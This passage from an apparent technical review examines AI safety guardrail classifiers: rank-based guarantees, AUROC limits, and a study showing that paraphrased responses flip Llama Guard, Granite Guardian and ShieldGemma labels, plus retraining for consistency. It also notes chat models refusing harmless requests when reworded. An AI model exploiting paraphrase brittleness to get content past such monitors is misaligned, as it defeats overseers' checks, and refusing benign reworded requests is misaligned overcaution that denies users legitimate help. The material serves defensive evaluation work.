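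The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, and the audit contains evidence against that assumption. Under exchangeability, the ranks of the harmless prompts should have been evenly distributed, but the largest gap between the observed and expected cumulative distributions was 0.13 to 0.28, depending on the classifier. The paraphraser may have softened the alarming words that the original prompts were chosen for. Tied scores could also have distorted the ranks.

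The trade-off between blocking and detection is easy to miss in a summary statistic. Llama-3.1-8B's guardrail had an AUC of 0.9937, which means a randomly chosen harmful record scored higher than a randomly chosen benign one 99.37% of the time. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) argues that this measure doesn't show how much protection remains at the low false-positive rates that deployed systems need. The paper recommends reporting the detection rate for each type of attack under a strict limit on false positives.

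Chat models can have a similar problem without a separate guardrail. *When Safety Blocks Sense* (2025) studies models that accept one wording of a harmless request and refuse a close paraphrase. Its 10,000 prompts include different wordings of the same intent, grouped together, and would also be a convenient place to look for false inclusions in a guardrail's verified regions.

### Responses that change class when reworded

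Pinneri and Louizos measure changes of class directly, using responses to ToxiGen prompts. In one of their examples, a guardrail classified two refusals differently. It gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

The tests covered two sizes each of Llama Guard 3, Granite Guardian 3.1 and ShieldGemma. Fewer than 1% of the responses that a guardrail had confidently classified as safe had a paraphrase that changed the label, compared with between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently classified as unsafe.

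The high rates in the second range are probably based on few responses. For example, 35.71% is 5 out of 14, and 53.12% is 17 out of 32. Larger groups could give the same percentages, but several of the other rates are also simple fractions. The rates also rise with the number of paraphrases, because a response is counted if any of its paraphrases changes the label.

Some of the paraphrases may have changed the meaning. The small language model that wrote them, Qwen 1.5 4B, also judged whether they were equivalent to the originals. On a standard set of sentence pairs rated by people, 64% of the pairs it accepted met the required level of similarity. Accepting only the pairs it was most confident about raised this to 92%, but identified only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. Its precision on real paraphrases is probably higher than 64%, because more of them are equivalent to begin with.

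Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guardrail to give all the paraphrases of a response the same score. When the target was the average score, the guardrails became more consistent partly by rating everything as safer, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. A more cautious target cut the average rate of label changes from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard and from 27.9% to 9.1% for the larger Granite Guardian, and accuracy rose by about two points for each.

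The improvement didn't always extend to unfamiliar styles. Pinneri and Louizos reworded responses as legal jargon, pirate talk, melodrama and imitation Shakespeare, none of which appeared in training. For the larger Granite Guardian, the share of confidently safe responses whose label changed rose from 18.9% before training to 26.9% after. For the larger ShieldGemma, it fell from 9.7% to 4.0%.
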